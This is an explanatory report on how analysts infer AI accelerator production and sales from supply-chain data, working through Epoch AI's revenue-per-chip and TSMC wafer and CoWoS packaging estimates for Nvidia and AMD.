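# Inferring AI accelerator shipments and buyers from supply-chain data

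## What is counted, and how a chip travels from factory to data centre

AI accelerators are data-centre processors built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia, which calls its accelerators graphics processing units (GPUs), sells most of the world's supply. Google and Amazon design their own, the TPU and Trainium. The number of accelerators and who holds them bear on how fast AI can advance and whether export controls work, but the makers rarely publish counts. Nvidia reported $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue for the three months to 25 October 2026. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), hyperscalers (the largest cloud and internet companies) accounted for $60.1 billion of that and all other customers for $47.5 billion. Outsiders have to infer how many chips the money bought, of which models and for which companies.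 They can do this because several companies handle each chip on its way to a data centre, and most of them publish accounts.

### From wafer to rack

A GPU of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which began shipping in late 2024, starts on a wafer, a 12-inch silicon disc, at TSMC. TSMC is a Taiwanese foundry (a company that makes chips designed by others) and produces most leading accelerators. Each wafer yields dozens of usable dies, the pieces that do the computing. TSMC books revenue when it ships the wafer, and every quarter it publishes its wafer revenue by process node, or generation of manufacturing technology. These figures are weak evidence about any one product, because TSMC makes phone and computer processors on the same lines. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the four largest US accelerator designers used only about 10% of TSMC's advanced logic capacity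 in 2025.

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the logic die. A B300, the later version of Blackwell, carries 288 gigabytes of it. The memory maker records the sale, and Nvidia holds the stacks as raw material until they go into a package. Public evidence on HBM is patchy. SK Hynix, for instance, said HBM made up 40% of its revenue from DRAM, the wider class of memory, in the last quarter of 2024.

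CoWoS, TSMC's advanced packaging process, joins dies and memory on a shared base layer. Nvidia already owns the dies by this point and lists them in its accounts as work in process. Epoch AI estimates that testing and cutting the wafer takes one to four weeks, and that packaging, final assembly and testing take about eight more. When packaging fails, both the dies and the memory are scrapped, so the factories always use more parts than the finished chips contain. TSMC does not disclose its packaging capacity, so the available figures are analysts' estimates.

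The finished package then joins Nvidia's stock of finished goods. In January 2026 that stock stood at $8.8 billion, alongside $8.8 billion of work in process and $3.8 billion of raw materials. These figures cover all of Nvidia's products, and accounting rules put them at manufacturing cost, well below the selling price. Converting them into a number of chips therefore means guessing both the GPU share and what each GPU costs to make.

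The chip is then sold, often to a company that will not run it. Nvidia's *Segment Information* includes distributors and ODMs, the contract manufacturers that assemble servers, among its direct customers. Nvidia books revenue on delivery to these direct customers, according to Epoch AI, so the location of the recorded sale can differ from that of the end customer. Nvidia estimated that 76% of its fiscal 2026 data-centre revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan was attributable to end customers in the United States and Europe.

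The server maker usually builds the GPU into an NVL72, a rack of 72 GPU packages, and sells it to a cloud company. The server maker records the sale as revenue, and the cloud company records the purchase as capital expenditure. The accounts of TSMC, a memory supplier, Nvidia, the server maker and the cloud company may then all include money spent on the same chip. Adding these amounts would count the chip several times, but an analyst can check one company's accounts against another's.

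The rack still needs power, cooling and network connections. CoreWeave, a newer cloud company that mainly rents out AI chips, once put the time from delivery to first revenue at about three months but had cut it to "within weeks" by late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Delays can also affect a whole product generation. In early 2025, overheating racks reportedly delayed many installations of the GB200, the form in which Nvidia sells most B200s, for months after cloud companies had received the hardware. Evidence at this stage comes from operators' statements about electrical power and satellite images of building sites.

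### Five different counts

A figure for "chips shipped" can refer to any of several points along this chain.

| Count | What it includes | Main public evidence | Delay after the previous step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made | All finished packages, sold or unsold | Wafer, packaging and memory supply; inventories | 9–12 weeks after Nvidia receives the logic die |
| Sold | Packages on which the chip company has booked revenue | Quarterly results | Usually under a quarter; several quarters in some cases |
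| Delivered | Chips in servers that have reached the final buyer | Server makers' sales; buyers' capital spending | No good public figure |
| Installed | Chips running in a data centre | Power capacity; satellite images | Weeks to about three months at CoreWeave |
| In use | Chips available to a particular AI developer | Developers' power figures and cloud bills | Depends on the rental contract |

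The number of chips made can be much larger than the number sold. In April 2025, the US government restricted exports of the H20, a slower Nvidia chip designed for China. Nvidia wrote down $1.9 billion of stock as a result, which Epoch AI converts into 600,000 to 700,000 chips. Reuters reported that Nvidia also held about 700,000 of its H200 chips at the end of 2025. All these chips had used wafers, memory and packaging capacity without producing any revenue. An estimate based on factory output should therefore exceed one based on sales by the number of chips added to stock, and a difference of that size does not mean that either estimate is wrong.

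Epoch AI assumes that a chip starts running between half a quarter and two quarters after Nvidia sells it, with a middle value of one quarter, but concedes that detailed evidence is lacking. Applying a typical delay to every chip can also mislead when sales grow quickly. For example, cumulative sales might grow from 100 chips to 300 over a year, with buyers installing a third of their chips at once and storing the rest for a year. At the end of that year, 167 chips would be running, made up of 100 installed at once (a third of 300) and 67 that had come out of storage (two-thirds of the first 100). Applying the typical one-year delay to every chip would give only 100.

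The company that uses a chip may not own it. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they run on and rent the rest from cloud companies, so Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) treats users separately from owners. A chip that Microsoft owns and OpenAI rents appears once in the ownership figures and once in the user figures. A chip counts as used if it is available to the developer, even when it is idle.

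### Two divisions

Most estimates rest on one of two identities:

- units sold = revenue from the chip ÷ average selling price
- units made = supply of a component ÷ amount of that component per chip

The H20 shows how chip shipments can be estimated from revenue. Reuters reported prices of $12,000 to $15,000 a card in early 2024, and later cited analysts who put that year's H20 revenue at just over $12 billion. Dividing the revenue by the price gives between 800,000 and a million chips; the analysts' own estimate was about a million. The calculation is easy because the revenue comes from a single product. Nvidia normally reports one total for all its data-centre computing products, including some software and server parts, so the estimator has to divide it among models with very different prices.

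Chip production can be estimated from components such as memory. A million B300s contain 288 million gigabytes of HBM. If 5% of packages fail, making that million takes about 303 million gigabytes. At that failure rate, a supply of 303 million gigabytes implies a million B300s, provided that all of it went into B300s. Most of the difficulty is in determining how much did, because memory makers and TSMC serve many customers and seldom break their output down by product.

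Comparing the two results requires aligning their dates. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC completes a logic wafer about ten weeks before the finished accelerator is sold, with a range of eight to fourteen. A quarter has thirteen weeks, so accelerators sold in the first ten weeks use wafers completed in the previous quarter, and Epoch AI assigns 10/13 of the wafers, or 77%, to that previous quarter. With a fourteen-week lag, all of the wafers would date from the previous quarter or earlier. For packaging and memory, Epoch AI assumes a lag of eight weeks and assigns two-thirds to the previous quarter. While output is growing fast, these assumptions shift a good deal of production between quarters.

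### What counts as one chip

In the generation before Blackwell, an Nvidia package held one large logic die, so "GPU" could mean the die or the package without changing the count. A Blackwell package holds two dies that work as a single processor. In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented a slide showing shipments of six million Blackwell GPUs. Its small print read "Blackwell and Rubin are 2 GPUs per chip" (Rubin is the next generation), so Epoch AI interprets the figure as three million packages. By that count, an NVL72, which has 72 packages, contains 144 GPUs. Nvidia also sells a "superchip" that combines two Blackwell packages with a general-purpose processor, so a loosely worded order for GB200s might refer to single packages or pairs.

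Prices per GPU almost always refer to the package, so dividing revenue by that price gives the number of packages. Estimates from wafer output start with a count of dies, and each Blackwell package uses two. A wafer that yields 40 good Blackwell dies therefore makes at most 20 packages, and an analyst who counts each die as a GPU will double the estimate.

Chips differ so much in speed that even a correct count of packages is a poor measure of computing power. A common unit for comparison is therefore the H100-equivalent, or H100e, named after the Nvidia chip most widely used in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. The H100 is specified at 1,979 trillion operations per second and the GB200 at about 5,000 trillion per package, so each GB200 package counts as 2.53 H100e and a full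 NVL72 rack as 72 × 2.53, or about 182. Amazon's Trainium2, at 1,299 trillion, counts as 0.66. These values are based on specified peak speeds, and real performance can differ.

The unit also helps estimate the gap between the chips a company owns and those it is running. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Meta owned 829,000 H100e at the end of 2024 and was running 562,000 of them, or 68% (90% interval 47% to 84%). Epoch AI based that share on an assumed installation delay, not on observations of Meta's data centres.

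### Quarters that do not line up

Nvidia's fiscal year ends in late January and takes the number of the calendar year in which it ends, so the quarter to 25 October 2026 was the third of fiscal 2027. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, has an offset calendar of its own. To fit such figures to calendar quarters, Epoch AI assumes that sales ran at a constant rate within each fiscal quarter. July to September 2026 contains the last 26 days of Nvidia's second fiscal quarter (total revenue $96.2 billion) and the first 66 days of its third ($115.8 billion). Each lasted 91 days, which gives:

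(26 ÷ 91 × 96.2) + (66 ÷ 91 × 115.8) ≈ $111.5 billion

Sales were rising throughout, so the method understates the July portion and overstates the rest, and the errors partly cancel.

Fiscal quarters can also differ in length. Nvidia forecasts revenue of $130 billion for the quarter after that, which has an extra week, as secwatch.observer notes. The total is 12% higher than the previous quarter's, but the weekly rate is about 4% higher.

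### Who makes the estimates

Epoch AI is the most open of the regular estimators. It publishes its methods and much of its code, and its sales data is free to download (You, Somala and Edelman, *AI Chip Sales Documentation*). SemiAnalysis, a chip and data-centre research firm, publishes some of its findings in public articles and sells its detailed models to investors and companies. Omdia and TrendForce are market research firms that sell reports mainly to the technology industry and give headline figures to the press. DIGITIMES is a Taiwanese technology newspaper with a research arm and close contacts among suppliers. Analysts at banks such as JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and HSBC write for investors, and their numbers usually reach the public second-hand.

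Apart from Epoch AI, these estimators generally keep their full models private, which makes disagreements hard to settle. JPMorgan estimated Broadcom's use of TSMC packaging in 2025 at 96,000 wafers, while Epoch AI estimated 81,000 for Google's TPUs. Other Broadcom customers may explain part of the gap, but Epoch AI could not confirm this without the bank's method. Epoch AI bases its estimates of who owns Nvidia's chips partly on figures from Omdia and Bloomberg analysts, so agreement with their results is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent estimates.

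## From Nvidia's reported revenue to numbers of chips

Most of the effort in Epoch AI's model of Nvidia's sales goes into splitting the revenue among chip models. For each fiscal quarter since early 2022, Epoch AI takes four steps:

1. Start with Nvidia's data-centre compute revenue, which excludes most of the networking equipment that links chips together.
2. Remove software and cloud services.
3. Divide the remainder among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia's executives told investors about that quarter's sales.
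4. Divide each model's revenue by an estimated price.

The second step is a small correction to remove revenue that doesn't come from hardware. Software and cloud services brought in about $2 billion in 2024, compared with roughly $100 billion of compute revenue, and Epoch AI assumes that hardware makes up 95% to 99% of compute revenue in any period.

The third step takes more judgement, because Nvidia does not publish sales by chip. Its executives sometimes give figures. They put Blackwell revenue at $11 billion for the quarter to January 2025, and at nearly 70% of compute revenue for the next quarter. At other times they are vaguer, saying only that H100 revenue in early 2023 was "much higher" than revenue from the older A100. For the B300, they mentioned "tens of billions" of dollars of sales by July 2025, which Epoch AI interprets as perhaps half of Blackwell revenue. A quarter later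 the B300's share was two-thirds.

Some products are too poorly documented to count separately. Epoch AI counts the H200, a 2024 version of the H100 with more memory, together with the H100. Both belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation. Epoch AI also combines the B100, which sold little, with the B200, and assumes zero sales of the L40, a cheaper data-centre GPU.

### Fiscal 2025 worked through

Nvidia's fiscal 2025, which ran from late January 2024 to 26 January 2025, is a convenient year for this calculation because Hopper chips dominated sales and Blackwell appeared only in the last quarter. Revenue from the H20, the slower chip for China, has to be subtracted first because the H20 sold for less than half the price of an H100. About 13% of Nvidia's 2024 revenue came from China, and analysts estimated H20 sales at just over $12 billion, so the calculation below uses $12.5 billion.

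| | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Compute revenue | 102.3 |
| Software and cloud, at 2.5% | −2.6 |
| H20 | −12.5 |
| Blackwell | −11.0 |
| Left for the H100 and H200 | 76.2 |

Epoch AI's middle price for the H100 and H200 in 2024 is $28,200, which gives:

$76.2 billion ÷ $28,200 ≈ 2.7 million chips

The same division gives about a million H20s at $12,200 each and 300,000 Blackwells at about $37,000 each, bringing the total to 4 million GPUs. The H20 made up an eighth of the hardware revenue but a quarter of the chips. Dividing all the hardware revenue by the H100 price, without first splitting it by chip type, would give 3.5 million.

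The price matters more than any other input. If the true average was 10% higher, at about $31,000, the estimate falls to 2.46 million H100s and H200s, and if it was 10% lower, the estimate rises to 3 million. The lower price changes the estimate slightly more because revenue is divided by price. Epoch AI's full price range for 2024, $25,000 to $32,000, gives between 2.4 million and just over 3 million chips.

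Errors in the revenue figures affect the chip count less. Raising the software and cloud share from 1% to 5% lowers the total by about 145,000 chips, or 5%. A 10% error in the $11 billion in Blackwell revenue would change the Hopper count by only 39,000.

### What Nvidia earns per GPU

The price used in the model should be Nvidia's compute revenue per GPU shipped. Press reports usually quote the price of a bare GPU or of a complete server or rack instead. A bare GPU's price is too low, because Nvidia also sells some complete servers and books their other parts as compute revenue. A rack's price is too high, because part of it pays for networking, which Nvidia books separately, and for parts that other companies supply.

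Epoch AI uses these ranges, with geometric means as midpoints:

| Chip | Period | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2022–2023 | $10,000–15,000 | $12,200 |
| H100 and H200 | 2023 | $27,000–35,000 | $30,700 |
| H100 and H200 | 2024 | $25,000–32,000 | $28,200 |
| H100 and H200 | 2025 | $22,000–30,000 | $25,600 |
| GB200, per GPU | 2024–2025 | $33,000–42,000 | $37,200 |
| GB300, per GPU | 2025 | $38,000–49,000 | $43,200 |

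Evidence for Hopper prices is thinnest for 2023, when buyers were competing for scarce H100s. SemiAnalysis estimated in May 2023 that Nvidia charged $195,000 for the eight GPUs in an H100 server, or about $24,000 each, and that the whole server cost about $34,000 per GPU. Epoch AI found no other report of H100s at $24,000 in mid-2023 and doubts that buyers could get that price without buying the whole server. In March 2024, CNBC wrote that analysts generally put the H100 at $25,000 to $40,000, but it did not distinguish chip prices from server prices.

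Later reports give lower prices and agree better with each other. SemiAnalysis told the *Financial Times* in September 2024 that Nvidia was selling H100s for $20,000 to $23,000 after recent price cuts. By 2025 it put the price of an eight-GPU server for hyperscalers at $190,000, or $23,700 per GPU including the server's other parts.

Epoch AI nevertheless set its ranges for 2024 and 2025 above most of these figures, partly because of the H200, which has 141 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory compared with the H100's 80. At $10 to $20 a gigabyte, the extra memory costs Nvidia about $1,000. If Nvidia earned its usual gross margin of about 75% on it, the H200 would have sold for about $4,000 more. Nvidia never said how many of its Hopper sales were H200s, although at least one analyst expected them to be the majority from mid-2024.

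Server parts are another reason for a higher figure. By one parts estimate, an eight-GPU H100 server, networking included, sells for 38% more than its GPUs alone, so the other parts make up about 28% (0.38 ÷ 1.38) of the server's price. But most buyers get their servers from companies such as Dell and Supermicro. A 2023 article cited by Epoch AI estimated that servers packaged by Nvidia brought in only 20% of its data-centre revenue. Multiplying the two shares, the extra parts would account for between 5% and 6% of that revenue, and some of them count as networking anyway.

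For Blackwell, the usual starting point is the price of an NVL72 rack. Estimates differ widely:

- SemiAnalysis puts a GB200 rack at $3.2 million to $3.5 million depending on the buyer, or $44,000 to $49,000 per GPU.
- HSBC puts the same rack at $2.6 million, or $36,000 per GPU.
- Other analysts' forecasts from mid-2024, before the racks were widely available, were about $3 million, or $42,000 per GPU.

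The next step is to subtract networking, which made up 18% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in one quarter of 2025. Epoch AI treats this as a rough ceiling for networking's share of a rack's price, because Nvidia also sells networking equipment that sits outside the racks. Taking 18% off SemiAnalysis's prices leaves $36,000 to $40,000 per GPU. Epoch AI settled on $35,000 to $40,000, then widened the range to $33,000 to $42,000, which it calls "somewhat unprincipled". Prices for GPUs sold outside racks are somewhat lower. In March 2024, Jensen Huang said a B200 would cost $30,000 to $40,000, and HSBC's price for the two-GPU superchip works out at $30,000 to $35,000 per GPU.

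There is less evidence for the GB300's price. HSBC estimates that a rack sells for $3 million, 15% more than its estimate for a GB200 rack. Apple reportedly paid $3.7 million to $4 million a rack, or $51,000 to $56,000 per GPU, but Apple buys far fewer AI chips than a hyperscaler and probably pays more for each. The B300 has about 100 gigabytes more memory than the B200. If memory costs Nvidia $15 a gigabyte and it earns a 75% margin, the extra memory would add $6,000 to the price of each GPU. Epoch AI estimates the GB300's price by adding 10% to 20% to its GB200 range.

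### The test against Huang's totals

In late 2025, Huang gave rare figures that can be used to check these estimates. He said that, excluding China, Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs and 3 million Blackwell GPUs (counted as packages) through October 2025. He also put Hopper revenue at $100 billion. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells.

| | Huang | Model | Difference |
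|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4.0 million | 4.3 million | +8% |
| Blackwell | 3.0 million | 2.54 million | −15% |
| Both | 7.0 million | 6.84 million | −2% |

The totals are close only because the two errors offset each other. They offset each other less when the chips are converted into computing power, because a Blackwell has far more computing power than a Hopper. If each Blackwell counts as 2.53 H100s, Huang's figures come to 11.6 million H100-equivalents and the model's to 10.7 million, 8% less.

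The Hopper result is also a weaker test of the method, because Epoch AI raised its Hopper price estimates for 2024 and 2025 partly in response to Huang's statement, the same statement used to check the result. Epoch AI describes no such adjustment to its Blackwell price estimates, so the 15% error for Blackwell is the better guide to the method's accuracy.

Huang's figures imply an average Hopper price of $25,000, but Epoch AI allocates about $126 billion of compute revenue to Hopper. At $25,000 each, that would be 5 million chips, which is unlikely to have been rounded down to 4 million. At $30,000 each, it would be 4.2 million, but the difference between $126 billion and $100 billion would still need explaining. If Huang was rounding to the nearest hundred billion, the figures don't conflict. Otherwise, some of the $126 billion must have come from other products. L40 sales could be part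 of the explanation, but they would have to approach $20 billion, and one analyst's forecast for 2023 was only $2 billion to $3 billion. Server parts and software could also account for more revenue than Epoch AI assumes, as could the A100 and Blackwell.

Rounding cannot explain the Blackwell gap. Huang's slide showed 6 million dies, but the model's 2.54 million packages contain 5.1 million. As Epoch AI points out, the head of a listed company would be more likely to round such a number down than up.

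Epoch AI suggests that it may have credited Hopper with revenue that belongs to Blackwell, which would explain why its Hopper count is high and its Blackwell count is low. At the midpoint prices, the model's Blackwells represent about $100 billion of revenue, or $39,400 each. Another 460,000 of them would add $18 billion. Taking that from Hopper would leave Hopper with $108 billion, close to Huang's $100 billion. But Nvidia's executives were fairly specific about the split between the generations in 2025, and an $18 billion error is hard to reconcile with what they said.

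The Blackwell prices could also be too high. To get 3 million packages from $100 billion, the average price would have to be 15% lower, at about $33,400. That is near the bottom of Epoch AI's range for the GB200 and below its entire range for the GB300. Buyers may have bought more of the cheaper versions, such as B200s outside NVL72 racks or the slower B100. The assumed share of the more expensive GB300 could also be too high, but pricing every Blackwell as a GB200 raises the count only to 2.7 million.

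Smaller errors in both the revenue split and the average price would be enough to explain the difference. Moving $8 billion of revenue from Hopper to Blackwell and cutting the average Blackwell price by 9% gives 3 million chips. Nothing Nvidia has published shows whether this happened, and Epoch AI leaves the difference unresolved. It is reasonable to expect this method to be off by about 15% for a single generation, at a time when Nvidia was still publishing its compute revenue and describing its product mix in some detail.

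### AMD, where the AI revenue is itself a guess

AMD, Nvidia's main rival in accelerators sold on the open market, discloses less. Its data-centre revenue combines sales of Instinct AI GPUs and EPYC server processors, and AMD seldom says how much comes from each. Epoch AI therefore has to estimate the AI revenue before it can divide by a price per chip.

For 2024 it had two fixed points. AMD said that Instinct revenue exceeded $5 billion for the year, and that sales of the MI300, its main AI chip at the time, passed $1 billion for the first time in the second quarter. Epoch AI filled in the other quarters with a rising share of data-centre revenue, from about 30% at the start of the year to 47% at the end. For 2025 the shares are looser still:

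| Quarter | Data-centre revenue | Assumed Instinct share | Instinct revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $3.67 billion | 35–45% | $1.3–1.7 billion |
| Q2 2025 | $3.24 billion | 25–40% | $0.8–1.3 billion |
| Q3 2025 | $4.34 billion | 40–53% | $1.7–2.4 billion |

The second-quarter dip reflects weak demand for the MI325X, a version of the MI300 with more memory, and new US export controls, which led AMD to take an $800 million charge on a chip made for China. The recovery followed the launch of the MI350 series. Epoch AI's written explanation gives the third-quarter share as 35% to 50%, slightly different from the range in its table, which suggests that the estimate is only loosely constrained.

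AMD's prices are uncertain too. Citi estimated that Microsoft pays about $10,000 for an MI300X, the main version of the MI300, and Epoch AI uses a range of $10,000 to $15,000. The range for the MI325X is $10,000 to $20,000, because large buyers probably got discounts while demand was weak. The MI350X and MI355X sell for $22,000 to $30,000.

The $5 billion gives a rough count for 2024. AMD supplied about 44,500 units of another version, the MI300A, for El Capitan, a US government supercomputer, and delivered most of them that year. At $6,000 to $7,500 each, they account for about $0.3 billion. If all the rest came from the MI300X, AMD sold between 310,000 and 470,000 of those chips.

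The third quarter of 2025 is harder to estimate. Dividing the lowest revenue by the highest MI350-series price gives 57,000 chips, and dividing the highest revenue by the lowest price gives 109,000. This range assumes that AMD sold only MI350-series chips. If some of the revenue came from the cheaper MI325X, the count would be higher.

Epoch AI cites no company-wide unit total from AMD to check its results against. An error in the AMD estimate would have a limited effect on a world total, because AMD's 2024 volume was roughly a tenth of the 4 million GPUs calculated above for Nvidia. An error of 100,000 AMD chips would change the two companies' combined total by just over 2%, but it would be serious for a question about AMD alone, such as how many accelerators one of its large customers holds.

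### Nvidia's new categories

Nvidia has since made the first step of the model harder. In its results for the quarter to April 2026, Nvidia (2026) began to divide its revenue into Data Center and Edge Computing, which covers PCs, game consoles, robots and cars. It now divides the data-centre part by type of customer, which helps to identify who bought the chips but not how many there were.

The data-centre total remains comparable over time. Our World in Data (2026) checked the eight quarters that Nvidia has published in both formats and found that Edge Computing equals the sum of the old categories outside the data centre.

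The split between compute and networking is harder to find in Nvidia's recent results. In May, Nvidia reported $60.4 billion for compute and $14.8 billion for networking "under the previous sub-markets". The results that Nvidia (2026) published in August give only a data-centre total of $89.0 billion, and Nvidia's quarterly revenue table in the new format has no row for compute or networking. The data-centre highlights of the November release, reproduced in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*, also give only the total, $107.6 billion. Nvidia also publishes a commentary by its finance chief and a fuller quarterly filing, and an estimator would check both for the missing figures before making assumptions.

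Without a published split, the estimator has to extend past shares:

| Period | Data centre ($ billion) | Compute ($ billion) | Compute share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 | 47.5 | 38.9 | 82% |
| Fiscal 2025 | 115.3 | 102.3 | 89% |
| Fiscal 2026 | 193.7 | about 162 | 84% |
| Quarter to April 2026 | 75.2 | 60.4 | 80% |
| Quarter to July 2026 | 89.0 | not in the release | |
| Quarter to October 2026 | 107.6 | not in the highlights | |

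The fiscal 2026 data-centre total comes from Nvidia's annual results. The compute figure is the sum of the $111.0 billion that Epoch AI records for the first three quarters and about $51 billion for the fourth. The fourth-quarter amount is derived from Nvidia's statement that compute revenue grew 18% in the following quarter.

Compute's share has been falling because networking is growing faster. In the quarter to April 2026, networking revenue was 199% higher than a year earlier and compute revenue was 77% higher. Compute revenue in the quarter to October was about $86 billion if its share held at 80%, or about $81 billion if it fell to 75%. That difference alone changes the estimated chip count by 6%, an uncertainty that arose when Nvidia stopped publishing compute revenue.

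### A rough count for the quarter to October 2026

If compute revenue was $86 billion, software and cloud made up 2.5% of it, and the rest came from GB300s at the 2025 midpoint price of $43,200, Nvidia would have sold about 1.9 million packages. Using Epoch AI's GB300 price range gives 1.7 million to 2.2 million, and assuming a compute share of 75% lowers the bottom end to 1.6 million.

These figures only illustrate the arithmetic, because they assume that Nvidia sold only GB300s, which is certainly wrong. Nvidia began shipping racks of its next generation, Vera Rubin, during the quarter. It gave neither a shipment count nor an average price for them, according to *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026). If Rubin made up a fifth of the hardware revenue and cost 50% more per GPU (both guesses), the central figure would fall from 1.9 million to 1.8 million.

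Other new products make compute revenue a less reliable guide to the number of GPUs sold. Nvidia now promotes its Vera general-purpose processor as a separate product, and in August it announced full production of the Groq 3 LPX, an accelerator of a different design for running AI models. If Nvidia includes sales of these products in compute revenue, the GPU count will be too high unless estimators subtract them. In 2025, Nvidia sold most of its general-purpose processors attached to Blackwells, so estimators could account for them in the price per GPU.

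Nvidia's statements about its 2026 results are of little use for checking such figures. On the May earnings call, as CIO Dive reported, finance chief Colette Kress mentioned "hundreds of thousands" of Blackwell GPUs deployed by hyperscalers and leading AI developers. Dividing that quarter's $60.4 billion of compute revenue in the same way as above gives about 1.4 million packages. The two numbers do not conflict, since Kress was describing installations by some customers, but "hundreds of thousands" is too vague to test the model. Huang's statement of late 2025 was far more useful because he gave dated, cumulative totals for each generation and said what they excluded.

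### The SEC inquiry

Every figure in this method depends on Nvidia's accounts. On 20 November 2026, Reuters reported that enforcement staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) were examining potential accounting issues at the company. For a chip count, the concern would be revenue recognition, the rules for when a company may record a sale. If Nvidia had recorded sales too early, the model would place chips in the wrong quarter but get the cumulative total nearly right. Recorded sales of chips that never reached a customer would also inflate the total.

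No public report has established that the SEC's inquiry into Nvidia's accounting concerns revenue recognition. Neither Reuters nor *The New York Times* could say which accounting issues were under review, according to Dina's *SEC examines Nvidia accounting as shares log longest slide since 2008* (2026), while *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the inquiry covers whether Nvidia's disclosures misled investors. The press has focused on Nvidia's decision in 2025 to report sales by the location of a customer's headquarters instead of its billing address, which removed Singapore from the breakdown. An AFP report, *Nvidia faces US accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* (The New Indian Express, 2026), described the link between this change and the inquiry as unclear. The change affects estimates of where the chips went but not total revenue. The inquiry is at an early stage and may end without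 charges.

Nvidia's balance sheet gives outsiders a limited view of when sales occur within a quarter. Receivables, which are sales recorded but not yet collected, rose 55%, from $40.7 billion in April 2026 to $63.1 billion in July, in a quarter when revenue grew 18%. Longer payment terms or a concentration of deliveries late in the quarter would produce that pattern without any fault in the accounts. Late deliveries would also break Epoch AI's assumption that sales are spread evenly within each fiscal quarter.

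## TSMC's wafers and packaging capacity as a measure of production

Factory output gives a second way to count accelerators that does not depend on when Nvidia records a sale. TSMC makes the logic wafers for most leading accelerators and then packages the chips using its CoWoS process. It publishes enough about its wafer revenue for outsiders to estimate the number of wafers. It publishes much less about packaging, but packaging is the better measure of AI chip production because AI chips use a much larger share of that capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest US accelerator designers used about 87% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in 2025, compared with about 10% of its advanced logic capacity.

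### Logic wafers from revenue

The wafer calculation divides TSMC's revenue from a process node by an assumed price per wafer. For the third quarter of 2025, TSMC (2025) reported total revenue of $33.1 billion and said that its 3 nm process brought in 23% of wafer revenue. Wafer revenue excludes packaging and other services. Epoch AI's figure for 3 nm that quarter, $6.64 billion, implies wafer revenue of about $29 billion, or 87% of the total. At Epoch AI's middle price of $20,000 a wafer:

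$6.64 billion ÷ $20,000 = 332,000 wafers

Applying the 23% to total revenue by mistake would give 381,000. Epoch AI's price range of $17,000 to $22,000 gives between 302,000 and 391,000.

SemiAnalysis has published its own counts of TSMC's 3 nm wafers for 2025, all of them lower:

| Quarter of 2025 | 3 nm revenue | Epoch AI | SemiAnalysis | Gap | Price implied by SemiAnalysis's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
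| First | $4.87 billion | 244,000 | 215,000 | 13% | $22,700 |
| Second | $6.03 billion | 302,000 | 285,000 | 6% | $21,200 |
| Third | $6.64 billion | 332,000 | 300,000 | 11% | $22,100 |
| Fourth | $8.01 billion | 400,000 | 385,000 | 4% | $20,800 |

The gap over the year is 8%. Epoch AI suggests that its use of a fixed price may be the cause, because the real average price changes with the mix of customers and process versions. If SemiAnalysis's counts are right, the average price was above Epoch AI's range in two of the four quarters.

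The fixed price of $20,000 per wafer works less well for 2026. TSMC's third-quarter revenue was $46.72 billion, with 3 nm at 33% of wafer revenue (黃, 2026, *台積電財報》Q3稅後純益達7,630億、EPS 29.43元 2奈米營收占比來到8%*). If wafers still made up 87% of total revenue, 3 nm brought in $13.4 billion, or 670,000 wafers at that price. But in March, Zeng (2026), in *Foundry 2.0*, put TSMC's target for 3 nm capacity at 165,000 wafers a month, or 495,000 a quarter. Zeng also reported that TSMC had raised wafer prices by more than 5%, which is far too little to explain the difference. Either TSMC has gone well past that target or the average 3 nm wafer now sells for about $27,000.

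Even an exact wafer count would not show how many wafers became accelerators, because other chips use the same processes. Apple alone probably buys more 3 nm wafers than all four AI designers combined. This may change as Nvidia moves from Blackwell, which uses a process in TSMC's 5 nm family, to Rubin, which uses 3 nm. UBS expects cloud AI products to make up 72% of demand for TSMC's 3 nm wafers in 2027, up from 35% in 2026, according to *谁在抢CoWoS？*, a July 2026 article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

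Yield, the share of dies that pass testing, adds more uncertainty. Epoch AI puts it at 50% to 85% for advanced processes, and lower for larger dies. If a wafer had room for 60 Blackwell dies, that range would give 30 to 51 good ones, enough for 15 to 25 packages before any packaging losses.

### Packaging capacity in 2025

A "wafer" of CoWoS capacity is a different object from a logic wafer. It is a wafer's worth of the base layers on which TSMC mounts finished dies and memory. Analysts quote capacity in these wafers per month, usually for the end of a year, and Epoch AI collected their figures:

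| End of year | CoWoS wafers per month |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| 2026 | 90,000–110,000 |

Epoch AI draws a straight line between each pair of year-ends and adds up the months. For 2025, the midpoints are 37,500 at the start and 70,000 at the end, which gives:

(37,500 + 70,000) ÷ 2 × 12 = 645,000 wafers

The total is 600,000 using the low ends of the ranges and 690,000 using the high ends. Assuming that capacity grew by a constant percentage each month, instead of a constant amount, makes less difference and gives about 625,000. Multiplying the year-end figure by twelve gives 840,000, which is 30% too high.

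TSMC's own statements allow a loose check on the straight-line estimate of CoWoS capacity. On its third-quarter 2025 earnings call, TSMC said advanced packaging was approaching 10% of revenue, according to Webull's *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*. That is a little under $3.3 billion. The straight-line method gives a capacity of about 173,000 wafers for that quarter, worth $2.1 billion to $2.9 billion at Epoch AI's prices of $12,000 to $17,000 per wafer. The other kinds of advanced packaging TSMC sells could plausibly account for the difference.

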